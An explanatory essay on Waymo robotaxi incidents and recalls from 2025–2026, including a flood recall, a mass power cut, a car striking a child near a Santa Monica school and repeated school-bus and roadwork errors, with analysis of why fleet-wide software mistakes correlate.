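Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 affected 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detects a lane that may be impassable and only slows down. Both people and sensors have difficulty judging the depth of water from its surface, and many drivers get it wrong. A careful driver who does not know the depth will not drive in. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), shows that Waymo at first relied on keeping its cars away from such places.

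In the power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars handled individual dark traffic lights well enough. The company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, treating each as a junction where everyone has to stop. The delays came from a surge of requests to remote staff, each of which would have been a reasonable precaution at a single broken light. The cars did not use the fact that all these lights had failed for the same reason, a connection a human driver would make after a few dark junctions. How well Waymo's update works won't be known until there is another large power cut.

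### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, as summarised in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital by ambulance.

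Waymo argued, using its own model of an attentive driver, that a fully attentive human in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If that figure is right, the human's car would have struck her with more than five times as much energy, since energy rises with the square of the speed. The claim is plausible because software can begin braking much sooner. The car probably did better at this part of the driver's task than a good human would have.

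Five days later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given its surroundings. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison doesn't address whether the car was cautious enough, because it places the human driver in the same spot at the same speed.

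If the car had been going slightly slower, it could have stopped before reaching the girl. Braking at a given rate over a given distance always removes the same amount from the square of the speed. Here, with speeds in mph, it removed at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is the square of about 15.9. Braking just as hard from the same point would therefore have stopped the car in time from any speed below about 15.9 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably above a school-zone limit of 15 mph moments before the crash. Because the speeds are approximate, the calculation cannot establish that the car would have stopped in time from 15 mph, but it would have at least come very close to stopping.

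Many human drivers would also have driven past the school at 17 mph or faster. A careful parent who had just dropped off a child there might have slowed to walking pace beside the parked cars, expecting somebody to run out.

After the collision, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the Waymo car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. In San Francisco in 2023, the Cruise car had pulled over before anyone checked where the injured woman was. The NTSB published preliminary findings in March, summarised in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, but it had not determined a probable cause. Both federal investigations appeared to be open in late November.

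### Why such failures persist

Some of these scenes, such as a pedestrian being thrown by one car under another, are so rare that a company may drive millions of miles without recording one. But a growing fleet encounters rare scenes more often as it drives more miles. At Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, an error as rare as Cruise estimated its own to be would occur between 2 and 20 times a year.

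Any professional driver meets school buses and roadworks every week, so rarity cannot explain why driverless cars misjudged them. These scenes all depend on social signals. A concrete wall stops a car whether or not the software identifies it, and sensors can measure where it is. But a row of cones leaves gaps wide enough to drive through, a bus with its stop sign out often has an empty lane beside it, and a raised palm takes up almost no space. Each works as a signal only because road users know who gave it and what that person may demand of them. The skill at finding free space that helps a planner avoid collisions can therefore lead it to drive where it should not.

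Several of the faults also arose from a conflict between two reasonable aims. For Cruise's software, the conflict was between staying put and clearing the lane. For Waymo's cars, it was between waiting and getting out of the way at school buses, and between avoiding hazards and respecting a closure in the Bay Area. An experienced driver settles such conflicts by asking what each rule is for. Waymo's remedies for the buses and the roadworks changed which aim took priority.

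Fixing one conflict between a car's aims may leave others unresolved. Software that balanced 20 aims would have 190 pairs that could conflict (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and which aim should come first may also depend on the place or time of day. After the Phoenix incidents in April, Waymo improved how its cars dealt with freeway closures, and in May they drove between cones in California. The June update dealt with construction zones, and in November a car tried to overtake a police cordon. The illegal passing of school buses looked the same from outside in October and January, but at least one of the January cases resulted from a human's wrong answer, not the fault Waymo had corrected.

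Software updates may help more than a list of recalls suggests, because the public learns about the variants of a problem that a fix missed and hardly ever about those it prevented. Still, the return of the same kind of incident within months is strong evidence that Waymo had not given its cars a general ability to recognize closed lanes.

Restricting where and when the cars operate is the more dependable remedy. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone, and one that is taken out of service in heavy rain will rarely encounter a flood. Waymo used this method for both problems while it looked for a better solution. But a city taxi service cannot avoid police officers, school buses or children.

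### The same mistake in every car

Unlike human drivers, cars that run the same software tend to make mistakes together. That is why seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day and three entered the same closure in November.

Suppose 100 vehicles pass each of 100 construction sites. If one human driver in a hundred misreads a closure, one car enters each site, 100 in total. If software misreads only one of the sites but every robotaxi there makes the same mistake, the total is still 100, but the workers at that site face all of them. A regulator who looks only at the average error rate will miss this, and the problem gets worse as a fleet grows. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

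The shared software also makes correction much faster, because a company can use what it learns from one near miss to improve thousands of cars. A human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. Waymo installed its school bus update in all 3,067 affected cars in 12 days. It owns the whole fleet, so it did not have to persuade customers to visit a workshop.

But a routine update had introduced the school bus fault. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and caused the first known violation on 22 September. If updates had needed official approval, as they do in Germany, an examiner might have caught the fault, but the faulty version could also have stayed on the road longer while the authority checked the correction.
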